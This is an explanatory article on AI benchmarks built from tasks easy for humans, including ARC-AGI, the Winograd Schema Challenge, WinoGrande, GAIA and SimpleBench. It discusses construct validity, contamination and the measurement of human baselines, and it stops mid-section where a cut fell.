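# Benchmarks built from tasks easy for humans as measures of general intelligence in AI

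## What these benchmarks are and what they claim to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which researchers use to score AI systems and compare them with one another and with people. Most designers who want a harder benchmark choose tasks that require more expertise, but some instead collect tasks that ordinary people could solve without training and that AI systems at the time failed. The best-known benchmarks of this kind began with grid puzzles like the following.

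The solver sees two worked examples, each a pair of coloured grids labelled "before" and "after". In the first pair, the "before" grid is black except for a red square near the left edge and a blue square in the same row near the right edge. In the "after" grid, the blue square is in the same place and the red square is right next to it. In the second pair, the "before" grid has a red bar at the top and a blue square directly below it at the bottom. In the "after" grid, the bar rests on the square. The solver then gets a new "before" grid, with a red L in the bottom right corner and a blue square directly above it near the top, and has to draw the "after" grid.

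*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of a thousand puzzles whose rules the solver must infer from examples. In a variation on one of them, a red L moves straight up until it touches a blue square. The solver isn't told that red shapes move, that blue ones stay put or that contact ends the movement, but two examples are enough to work this out.

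ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, describes them with the motto "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". It argues that the human mind is the only proof so far that general intelligence can exist, so a machine that cannot do what people do without effort probably lacks some part of general intelligence. This is a fairly good argument about what failure shows. Success is weaker evidence that a machine has acquired the missing part, because it may have reached the right answer by a method no person would use.

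### The contrast with expert exams

An alternative is to test machines on what only specialists can do. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. They tried each question on leading language models and threw it out if the models answered correctly. FrontierMath, which the research institute Epoch AI launched in late 2024, goes further in mathematics. More than seventy mathematicians wrote its problems, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), and Epoch AI kept them unpublished. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes the typical problem as one that a professional mathematician might work on or give to a very gifted graduate student, with a single exact number as the answer so that a computer can mark it. At launch, AI systems solved about 2% of the problems.

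A high score on an exam like this is evidence of general ability in a person, but the same inference does not hold for a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A machine's makers may have programmed the skill in, or supplied far more practice material than a person could get through in a lifetime. Phan and colleagues claim only that a high score would suggest expert-level capability on closed-ended academic questions.

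Expert exams can test reasoning as well as memory. FrontierMath problems demand a lot of reasoning, and because they were new when written, no model could have looked up the answers. The advantage of grid puzzles is that failures are easier to interpret. A system that fails a problem in algebraic number theory may have lacked a theorem or been unable to use the theorems it had. A puzzle made of red and blue shapes requires no theorems, so a missing theorem can't explain the failure.

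### Why easy tasks can be hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to bring computers to an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives two examples. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but machines could do it in the 1950s. People can easily pick out every cat in a photograph, but machines didn't match them at this until the 2010s.

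Moravec argued that seeing and moving are harder to copy than abstract thought because natural selection has had far longer to refine them. Erdil thinks age alone is not enough, since communication is also old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that the skill must have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. He also suggests that the pattern seems odd because people call a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well, and long selection tends to produce that uniformity. If he is right, calling a task easy mostly reflects how little people differ at it and is a poor guide to how much machinery the task needs.

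The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. In his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested this pattern on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers rarely discuss either kind because they don't find them interesting. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to confirm the pattern.

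Designers of these benchmarks look for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Finding such tasks shows that a gap exists at the time, but not that it is deep or will last. Object recognition was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox, but Narayanan notes that people stopped using it after the deep learning advances of 2012 and 2013.

Grid puzzles don't fit Moravec's observation well, because he counted intelligence tests among the things that come easily to computers, and Chollet compares the format of his puzzles to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic IQ test. The case for them rests more on the distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced in the 1940s. Crystallized intelligence is the use of learned knowledge and procedures, while fluid intelligence is the ability to deal with a problem for which one has no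 procedure ready.

Cattell's student John Horn illustrated the difference with a riddle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others go barefoot and the rest wear two shoes. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra writes x for the number of one-legged patients and gets x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 = 100. A child who doesn't know algebra may notice that the one-legged and two-legged patients both average one shoe each, and also get 100.

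ARC Prize says that its benchmarks target fluid intelligence and that it excludes learned knowledge to make comparisons fair. A puzzle containing written English, for instance, would disadvantage people who cannot read English and AI systems not trained on English text. However, psychologists inferred fluid intelligence from the way people's test scores vary together, and as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out, the concept describes how individuals differ without specifying the process that produces their performance. A machine could therefore do well on a test of fluid intelligence without having whatever makes people do well on it.

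### What goes into a score, and what can spoil it

Even a test of adaptation to something new has to assume some prior knowledge. The ARC-AGI designers allow only **core knowledge**, a small set of concepts that people are thought to have from early childhood: objects, counting, basic geometry and agents with goals. The theory comes mainly from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Anyone who solves the puzzle above uses core knowledge to treat a patch of red cells as a single object that remains the same object when it moves. A puzzle in which green meant "go" would not be allowed, because people learn that meaning from their culture. The boundary is not always so clear. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) warns that even what counts as an object in a grid can depend on context.

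**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures what its designers want it to measure. A driving test in an empty car park has low construct validity as a measure of safe driving in traffic, even if the examiner scores it accurately. Chollet argues that designers of an intelligence benchmark should establish its validity experimentally, by measuring how strongly success on the benchmark correlates with success on a range of real-world tasks.

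**Goodhart's law**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that even a valid measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. If a school has to publish its pupils' marks on a list of fifty words, the teachers will teach those fifty words, and the marks will improve faster than the pupils' ability to spell. Chollet reports a similar effect on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where the winning programs are often too specialised for the contest to be used on the real problem behind it.

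**Contamination** is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a system's training data. Like a leaked exam paper, it can raise scores, and a model's output sometimes shows signs of it. ARC-AGI puzzles encode colours as digits. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt neither named the benchmark nor explained the code, yet the model's written reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC-AGI material. That seems right, but knowing the colour code doesn't prove that the model had seen any of the hidden puzzles.

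Benchmark organisers usually hide some puzzles so that developers cannot fit their programs to them. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three test sets. Anyone can see the public set. Testers use the semi-private set only on models that they reach through a company's interface, so that company's computers receive the tasks. They keep the private set for offline competitions. Even a private set becomes less reliable with reuse, because every published score reveals a little about the puzzles. A team can keep the changes that raise its score, and so fit its program to puzzles it has never seen. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the organisers gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them.

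A benchmark reaches **saturation** when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Phan and colleagues cite MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Leading models had passed 90% on it by the beginning of 2025, so a much better model could gain only a few points.

### Three meanings of "easy for humans"

The designers of these benchmarks like to report that humans can solve 100% of the tasks. It is natural to picture an ordinary person getting everything right, and that is usually a mistake. Suppose that ten people each try the same ten puzzles, with these invented results:

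| Puzzle | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who solved it, out of 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Every puzzle has at least two solvers, so the designers can truthfully report that humans solve 100% of them. The numbers in the table add up to 45 successes in 100 attempts, so the average person scores 45%. The designers could also use one person's score as the human baseline. Suppose the ten people solved 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 puzzles. If the designers choose the second-best person, human level is 70%.

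Nobody in this group scored 90% or higher. The 100% figure is also guaranteed in advance if the designers drop every puzzle that fewer than two people solved, as they would have done with an eleventh puzzle that only one person could solve. An AI system that solves six of the ten puzzles can accurately be described as 15 points above the average person, 10 points below the baseline or 40 points below "humans".

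The real figures differ in the same way. Chollet and colleagues admitted a task to the test sets of ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people from the general public had solved it, which yields the 100%. People's success rate was 75% when averaged by task and 66% across all attempted test grids. Between two and ten people tried each task, so a task could qualify whether two of two people solved it or two of ten. For ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks are small games, ten people tried each game and at least two had to finish it, although *ARC-AGI-3* notes that six or more finished many of the games.

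ARC-AGI-3 also uses a chosen baseline. For each level of a game, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this leaves out people who never completed the level, the baseline may not represent a typical person.

Still, these tasks are accessible, unlike those in Humanity's Last Exam. Chollet and colleagues recorded their 407 testers' occupations and experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles, and found no clear relationship between these factors and performance. Among solved test grids, the median time was 2.2 minutes. "Easy for humans" is a loose way of saying that each task can be solved in a short sitting by at least two people without special training.

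### The cases

The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. GAIA consists of everyday research errands, such as tracking down a fact through several web pages and a file. SimpleBench contains trick questions about ordinary situations. Chollet based ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles, on a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. ConceptARC groups simpler grid puzzles by concept, to test whether a system that solves one puzzle about "inside" and "outside" also solves variations of it. ARC-AGI-2 also uses grid puzzles, but each combines more rules than those in ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 is a series of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored by how many actions the player needs compared with a person.

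## The Winograd Schema Challenge: pronoun questions that language models learned to answer

The oldest of these benchmarks consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but if the last word is "small" instead, they take it to mean the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example, in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence.

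Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 to test machines with a collection of these pairs. A year later, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern made the full case for replacing the Turing test with them. In the Turing test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a person. They objected that the machine has to pretend to be somebody, and that it can get through a short conversation by joking and changing the subject. A machine can't evade a question with two possible answers in this way, and marking the answer takes no expertise.

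### Why one changed word matters

A reader answers the trophy question using knowledge that the sentence leaves out. An object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container, so when it doesn't fit, either it is too big or the container is too small. "It" therefore refers to the trophy when the sentence says "too big" and to the suitcase when it says "too small."

A program might skip this reasoning and use a rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun". The rule picks the suitcase both times, so it gets one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong. Testers pick one sentence at random from each pair, so the rule scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. Any other rule that ignores the changed word fails in the same way.

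The changed word can reveal the answer, so the designers excluded some pairs. In a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program can ignore most of the words, since pills don't get pregnant. A sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast is also unsuitable, because texts often mention racecars and speed together. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so counting which words appear together shouldn't help much. Levesque and colleagues called such questions "Google-proof", provided nobody had posted the answers on the web. They believed a program would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and social life, and that its makers would most likely have to write this knowledge in a formal language.

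### Human scores and the 2016 contest

Good schemas were hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that Davis wrote most of the collection, at about three an hour. Many researchers used a version with 273 sentences. That is a small set, but Kocijan and colleagues point out that even 100 sentences are plenty to distinguish a guesser, who gets about 50%, from a person, who gets about 95%.

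The designers had expected people to score close to 100%. David Bender found a score of 92.1% on 143 of the schemas in 2015, and *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) later reported 96.5%. To prepare for a contest, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz gave 21 people 89 schemas and 108 other pronoun problems, and the participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 2016). The organisers then kept 60 questions of each kind on which people reliably gave the intended answer, which is partly why the contest questions were easy for humans.

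The contest took place in July 2016 at IJCAI, an international AI conference. The first round used pronoun problems from sources such as novels. These problems are easier to collect than schemas. In an example from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. A reader can tell that "she" is Mrs. March because the baby is the mother's.

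Six systems entered the first Winograd Schema Challenge, and the best got 58% of the 60 first-round problems right. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that none of them reached the second round, which contained the schemas. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the facts needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones.

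### From guessing to 90%

Sharma reported in 2019 that his program could solve 84.2% of 285 sentences if a person put each one into formal terms and supplied the relevant background facts. It solved fewer than half when software analysed the sentences instead. The difficulty lay in reading the sentences and finding the facts, since the program could do the reasoning once it had both.

Language models made this preparation unnecessary. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict missing or following words, so it can estimate how probable a sentence is. In 2018 Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, which gives one sentence ending "because the trophy is too big" and another ending "because the suitcase is too big". They took whichever sentence the model rated more probable as its answer. Later researchers used larger models, and many also fine-tuned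 them, which means that they trained them further on examples of the task. Kocijan and colleagues give these scores on the 273 sentences:

| Year | System | Fine-tuning on similar questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes, on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
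| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

The 273 sentences had been on the web for years, and GPT-3's training text included some of them. But leaked answers probably don't explain the whole rise. Another version of the challenge drew its 145 test questions from a previously unreleased collection. In June 2019 a group of RoBERTa models scored 89.0% on that version. People scored 96.1%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored about 65%.

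### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, which even expert writers find hard to avoid. They built WinoGrande to be much larger and to contain fewer such patterns. Each question has a blank in place of the pronoun, and the solver chooses which of two nouns or names belongs there.

Paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the sentences in pairs. To keep them from repeating themselves, the researchers gave each worker a random how-to article and required both sentences to include a word from it. This produced 77,000 questions. Three other workers then checked each one. The researchers kept a question if most of the checkers answered it correctly, the checkers agreed that one answer was clearly more plausible, and the words next to the blank didn't give away the answer. About 53,000 questions passed.

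The next stage was *adversarial filtering*, in which designers use a model to find the questions that are too easy for machines and throw them out. Their algorithm, AFLite, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard those. Use the resulting model to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of the embeddings, and have each classifier guess the answers to the questions it wasn't trained on.
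3. For each question, calculate the share of these guesses that were correct. If it was at least 75%, the question is a candidate for removal. Remove the 500 candidates with the highest shares.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until a round finds fewer than 500 candidates.

In one question that AFLite removed, a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Loves" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program can match them without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. In the other sentence of the pair, the last word is "dull", which matches "ignores" because both are negative. A person checking the questions one by one might miss this pattern, but a classifier trained on thousands of them can learn it.

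AFLite left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 formed the test set. People scored 94.0% on it, based on the majority answer of three workers for each question. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including most of those AFLite had removed, and 58.6% after training on only 640. The gap between people and RoBERTa was partly due to AFLite's use of RoBERTa embeddings to decide which questions to remove.

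The gap soon closed, and by 2021 a fine-tuned system called UNICORN had reached about 91%. Models without special training for WinoGrande have done somewhat worse. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given a few worked examples first, and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. These figures date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how well current models perform. They are also not strictly comparable with UNICORN's, because the test answers are not public and many researchers use the 1,267 validation questions instead.

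Kocijan and colleagues criticize WinoGrande for including questions that a web search can answer. In one, a doctor has diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the solver must say which of them had terrible nerves. The answer is easy to find because "anxiety" and "nerves" so often appear together. Other questions contain their own answer or make little sense. AFLite also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By their count, 56% of the filtered questions have no partner, although Sakaguchi and colleagues put it at about a third. A question without a partner lacks the main safeguard of the original design, in which a rule that ignored the changed word would get one of the two questions wrong.

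### Looking for shortcuts

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, restored that safeguard by changing the scoring. They gave a model a point only if it answered both sentences of a pair correctly, so a program that guesses would score 25% instead of 50%. They tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande, using only questions that had a partner:

| Test | Pairs | Single sentences correct | Pairs correct |
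|---|---|---|---|
| Original challenge | 136 | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| WinoGrande | 284 | 71.5% | 58.5% |

Anyone who makes mistakes will usually score lower on pairs than on single sentences. A person who gets 92% of single sentences right would get between 84% and 92% of pairs right, depending on how many of the mistakes fall in the same pairs. The model scored 79.4% on pairs, a little below that range.

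The two percentages also imply that the model got both sentences right in 108 of the 136 original pairs and exactly one right in the other 28. Getting exactly one right means choosing the same noun both times, so in about a fifth of the pairs, changing the key word, the only difference between the two sentences, did not change the model's answer. In the other four-fifths it switched correctly, which no rule like "choose the nearest noun" could achieve.

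A shortcut that uses the changed word could still work. To look for such shortcuts, Elazar and colleagues cut the sentences until they made no sense. In one version they deleted both candidates, which left "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part containing the pronoun. The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, and without giveaways it should have scored 50%. It scored 61% and 65% on the two versions of the original challenge and 53% on both versions of WinoGrande. This is good evidence that some of the original sentences contain giveaways or that the model had memorised them, but it leaves most of the gap between 50% and 90% unexplained.

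Simple word associations explain little of the model's success. In 2018, Trichelair and colleagues identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. When Elazar and colleagues left such sentences out, the model's score on single sentences fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%.

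Elazar and colleagues also tested how much the models had learned before any fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the changed word and had each model choose between the two possibilities, such as whether the trophy is too "large" or too "small". On WinoGrande, even the best model got only 20.8% of pairs right, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that the models perform randomly without fine-tuning, and that most of the apparent progress came from training on thousands of similar questions. On the original challenge, the best model got 57.6% of pairs right, but they gave these results less weight because of the giveaways.

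The conclusion about fine-tuning has not held up well. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came close to the fine-tuned systems with at most a few dozen examples to show them the format. These models must have learned to resolve such pronouns mainly from ordinary text, unless many of the questions had leaked into their training data.

### What the designers concluded

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped propose the challenge, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with three co-authors. The paper accepts that machines have largely overcome the challenge. It says the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning.

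Their main explanation is that they had confused a task with one way of doing it. People seem to resolve these pronouns with common sense, and the designers had assumed that a machine would have to do the same. Kocijan and colleagues now think a model trained on half a trillion words can learn enough patterns of language to choose the right noun without being able to use the underlying fact anywhere else. For example, a model could apply the fact that a large object won't fit into a small container to pronouns, but fail to apply it to packing a van or pouring milk into a bottle. They add that the schemas cover only part of common sense. Only one, for instance, concerns what one person knows about another's beliefs, and none concerns ethics.

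As evidence, they cite studies in which models that had picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for it. They also mention nonsensical answers from language models and mistakes by speech transcription, video and robotic systems. These failures show that the systems of the time lacked reliable common sense despite their scores. They are little evidence about later models, which would need new tests.

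Several people had foreseen this outcome. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email in February 2011 that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did not address the problem of understanding. The computer scientist Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that scored 72.5%.

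### Did the goalposts move?

A sceptic could say that the designers changed the standard once machines had met it, and the original proposal gives this some support. Levesque and colleagues wanted to judge machines by behaviour, as Turing had. They claimed that anything that answered the questions correctly would very probably be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. They dismissed the philosopher John Searle's argument that a system could behave correctly without understanding anything. They also wrote that if statistical methods worked better than written-down knowledge, "so be it". Ten years later, when machines scored near the human range, two of them objected that the machines might be using the wrong method. Kocijan and colleagues also regretted that the challenge had not required explanations, which the designers had left out because they saw no clear way to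 mark them.

The proposal was more cautious than these passages suggest. It also stated that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. It called for a hidden set of schemas and offered no training examples. The RoBERTa model that scored 90.1% had trained on tens of thousands of similar questions and was answering sentences that had been public for years. Hofstadter made his objection before any machine had come close to passing, so he can hardly have been raising the standard in response to a machine's success.

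The charge seems fair about pronouns. By 2020 language models could resolve them nearly as well as people, and it would be wrong to deny that they had this ability because they learned it from text. But the charge gives weaker support to the larger claim that the models had common sense. Someone who judges a machine purely by its behaviour can still want to see more than one kind of behaviour, especially when pronoun resolution turned out to be learnable on its own.

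Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any benchmark made of many small instances of one simple task can test common sense, because someone can always collect similar examples and train a system on them. They suggest having machines read a long document and answer open questions about it in their own words, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. They acknowledge that such answers are much harder to mark automatically.

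## GAIA and SimpleBench: everyday errands and trick questions

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 tasks that can take many steps but end in an answer of one or two words, which a computer can mark easily. The team, from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, wrote the questions with help from paid annotators. The solver typically has to find a fact on the web, or open an attached file such as a spreadsheet, and work out the answer from it. A program compares this answer with the correct one, ignoring small differences in format, and gives no credit for coming close.

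GAIA's designers wanted tasks that are simple in concept, even if tedious. They thought expert exams had become a poor guide, since GPT-4 already scored 86.4% on MMLU, where people without specialist knowledge scored 34.5%. In their view, a machine will have general intelligence only when it handles ordinary errands as robustly as the average person does.

### An eight-minute errand

One GAIA question concerns a clinical trial of the bacterium H. pylori in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018. The solver must use the website of the US National Institutes of Health to find how many patients actually enrolled. The annotator who wrote the question took eight steps and eight minutes to find the website, search it for "h pylori acne", narrow the results to clinical trials, open the matching one, check its dates, switch to a table view and read off the number, 90. None of this takes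 medical knowledge, but opening the wrong trial would lead to a wrong answer.

That question belongs to Level 1, the easiest of three levels. The designers sorted questions roughly by how many steps and tools the annotators used. Level 1 has 146 questions, Level 2 has 245 and Level 3 has 75. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The solver has to identify the smaller one, find out which NASA astronaut group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, in minutes, leaving out anyone who never went. The answer is White, with 5,876 minutes.

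Long errands are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete a five-step errand 77% of the time, a ten-step errand 60% of the time and a twenty-step errand 36% of the time. A system that can do each step individually can therefore still score low on GAIA because of occasional mistakes.

### Where the human score of 92% comes from

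Writing a question with exactly one right answer is surprisingly difficult. For example, a question that relies on a Wikipedia article may need to specify a date, because the article may change. Two new annotators independently answered each of GAIA's 623 draft questions. Only 68% were valid as written, and at Level 3 only 47% were. GAIA's designers repaired or removed the rest, and acknowledge that some ambiguities probably remain.

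The human score is based only on the same two annotators' answers to valid questions. A question counted as valid if both gave the expected answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. Questions that both annotators got wrong therefore could not lower the score. Since 8% of the answers were wrong, one annotator or the other must have gotten about one valid question in six wrong. At Level 3, where people scored 87%, the share was about one in four.

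These good results come from a small group of graduates rather than average people. They could do the errands reliably, usually in 7 to 18 minutes. The annotators all lived in the United States, and all seem to have had a university degree. Mialon and colleagues describe the people who wrote and checked the questions in percentages that would fit a group of 23.

### What tools add to the score

The scores at launch, in November 2023, were as follows:

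| Solver | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that the researchers chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 choose its own tools | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Reading the first page of web search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

Over all 466 questions, GPT-4 scored about 4% without tools and 15% with plugins, which let it do things such as browse the web and run calculations. Plugins helped, for example, on a question asking for the city where some Vietnamese specimens described by the zoologist Kuznetzov ended up. Without a browser, GPT-4 replied that it couldn't look this up. With a browser, it ran one search, found a catalogue whose title mentions the Zoological Institute in St. Petersburg, and answered correctly. Its failure without the browser shows only that it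 lacked access to the catalogue.

Tools help little if a system uses them badly. AutoGPT scored about 5% overall, and at Level 2 it did worse than GPT-4 without tools. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but researchers picked suitable plugins for each question, which is part of the work a general assistant should do. Mialon and colleagues call this score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could achieve if it selected plugins well.

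A few GAIA questions are puzzles that require no tools. In one, somebody has taken a Rubik's cube apart and lost a piece with two colours. All the blue pieces have been found, as have the two-coloured pieces with orange or red on them and every green piece that borders yellow. The lost piece can therefore have only green, white or yellow on it. It can't be green and yellow, because that piece has been found, and it can't be white and yellow, because those colours are on opposite faces, so it must be green and white. GPT-4 answered red and yellow, although it had just written that the red pieces had been found.

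### Later GAIA scores

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares 14 models on GAIA, using two programs to connect them to their tools. Claude Opus 4 got the best result, 64.8%, at a high reasoning setting in HAL Generalist Agent, and the run cost $666. In the other program, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, it scored 57.6% and the run cost $1,686. The reasoning settings also differed, so the software may not explain the whole gap. But OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% at a low reasoning setting in HAL Generalist Agent and 55.8% at a high setting in Open Deep Research, so the choice of software can matter more than extra reasoning. The effects of the model and the software are also hard to separate on ARC-AGI-3.

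The models in this comparison came out between February and August 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Their scores also come from the 165 questions whose answers GAIA's designers published to help developers, not from the 300 whose answers they withheld. The public answers may have been in a model's training data, and an agent with a web browser might find them during the test. The figure of 64.8% could therefore be too high.

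Two further details make GAIA scores hard to compare. An agent may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, because it retrieves live web pages and each step depends on earlier ones, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out. Some developers also count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent system, distinguishes this measure, Pass@N, from Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. A system with a 60% chance of solving each question would score about 94% with three independent attempts, which is above the human score. But a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which attempt to trust.

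Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay as answers leaked and the web changed. They wrote that "static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested replacing faulty questions every year. They also argued that leaks should do less harm than in a multiple-choice test, because a reader can check whether the system's written reasoning leads to its answer. But the official marking program grades only the final answer, so this safeguard works only if somebody reads the reasoning.

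### SimpleBench and the melting ice cubes

SimpleBench consists of short multiple-choice questions about space, time and social behaviour, many of which contain misleading detail. Answering them involves no errands and requires no browser. Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, and his colleague Hemang released the benchmark in October 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Guessing would yield about 17%.

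Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* reproduces one of SimpleBench's ten public questions. While frying an egg, Beth adds four ice cubes to the pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, an unstated number at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes a minute. The solver must say how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

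The right answer is 0, because ice melts in a hot frying pan, so no arithmetic is needed. The options also include 20 and 11, which come from calculating the number of cubes added. An average of five over four minutes makes 20 cubes in total, so Beth must have added 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 in the third minute.

A model may answer this question wrongly even if it has the relevant knowledge about ice. School mathematics problems often describe odd situations, and pupils learn to ignore the oddity and calculate. A model trained on thousands of such problems may treat this question as another one. The designers reduce this risk by instructing models to pick "the most realistic answer", but the solver still has to recognise a trick question. SimpleBench therefore measures resistance to distraction as well as knowledge of the everyday world.

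The decoys seem to have worked on early models. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, close to the 17% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o mini scored only 10.7%, probably because the decoys drew it to wrong answers.

### How close models have come to people

The nine people who tried SimpleBench scored 83.7%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives this figure along with the models' scores, and the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko recorded the change of leader in June 2026:

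| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9% |

SimpleBench still describes people as outperforming every tested model, but the remaining gap is 1.8 points, or about four of the 213 questions. The human average is too uncertain to show whether people are slightly ahead, level or slightly behind. It comes from nine participants, who answered only some of the questions. If their individual scores typically differed from the average by nine points, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, the average would be uncertain by about three points.

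In their 2024 report, quoted in *Simple Bench Public*, SimpleBench's designers explain that their small, self-funded team could not recruit enough volunteers for "statistically robust human averages". On an older web page, Philip claims that English speakers, including bright high-school students, can score over 90%. That figure is higher than the nine-person average but needn't conflict with it, since it describes what some people can score.

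Keeping most of the questions secret is meant to stop models from memorising the answers, according to a Freethink article about the project. The secrecy is only partial, like that of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Philip reports that specialists with doctorates have vetted the questions, but outsiders can't check the secret ones for faults, whereas they can check GAIA's public questions.

At launch, the designers also tried a prompt tailored to the benchmark. It improved scores only slightly, and they concluded that "fundamental limitations remain" in the models, though they expected scores to rise with time. The best score has since nearly doubled. Further development of language models has removed most of whatever limited them, at least for questions of this kind.

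### The same problem with different numbers

A model can answer a question correctly and still fail when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Alice in Wonderland* with a very short problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the solver must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, since Alice is also his sister.

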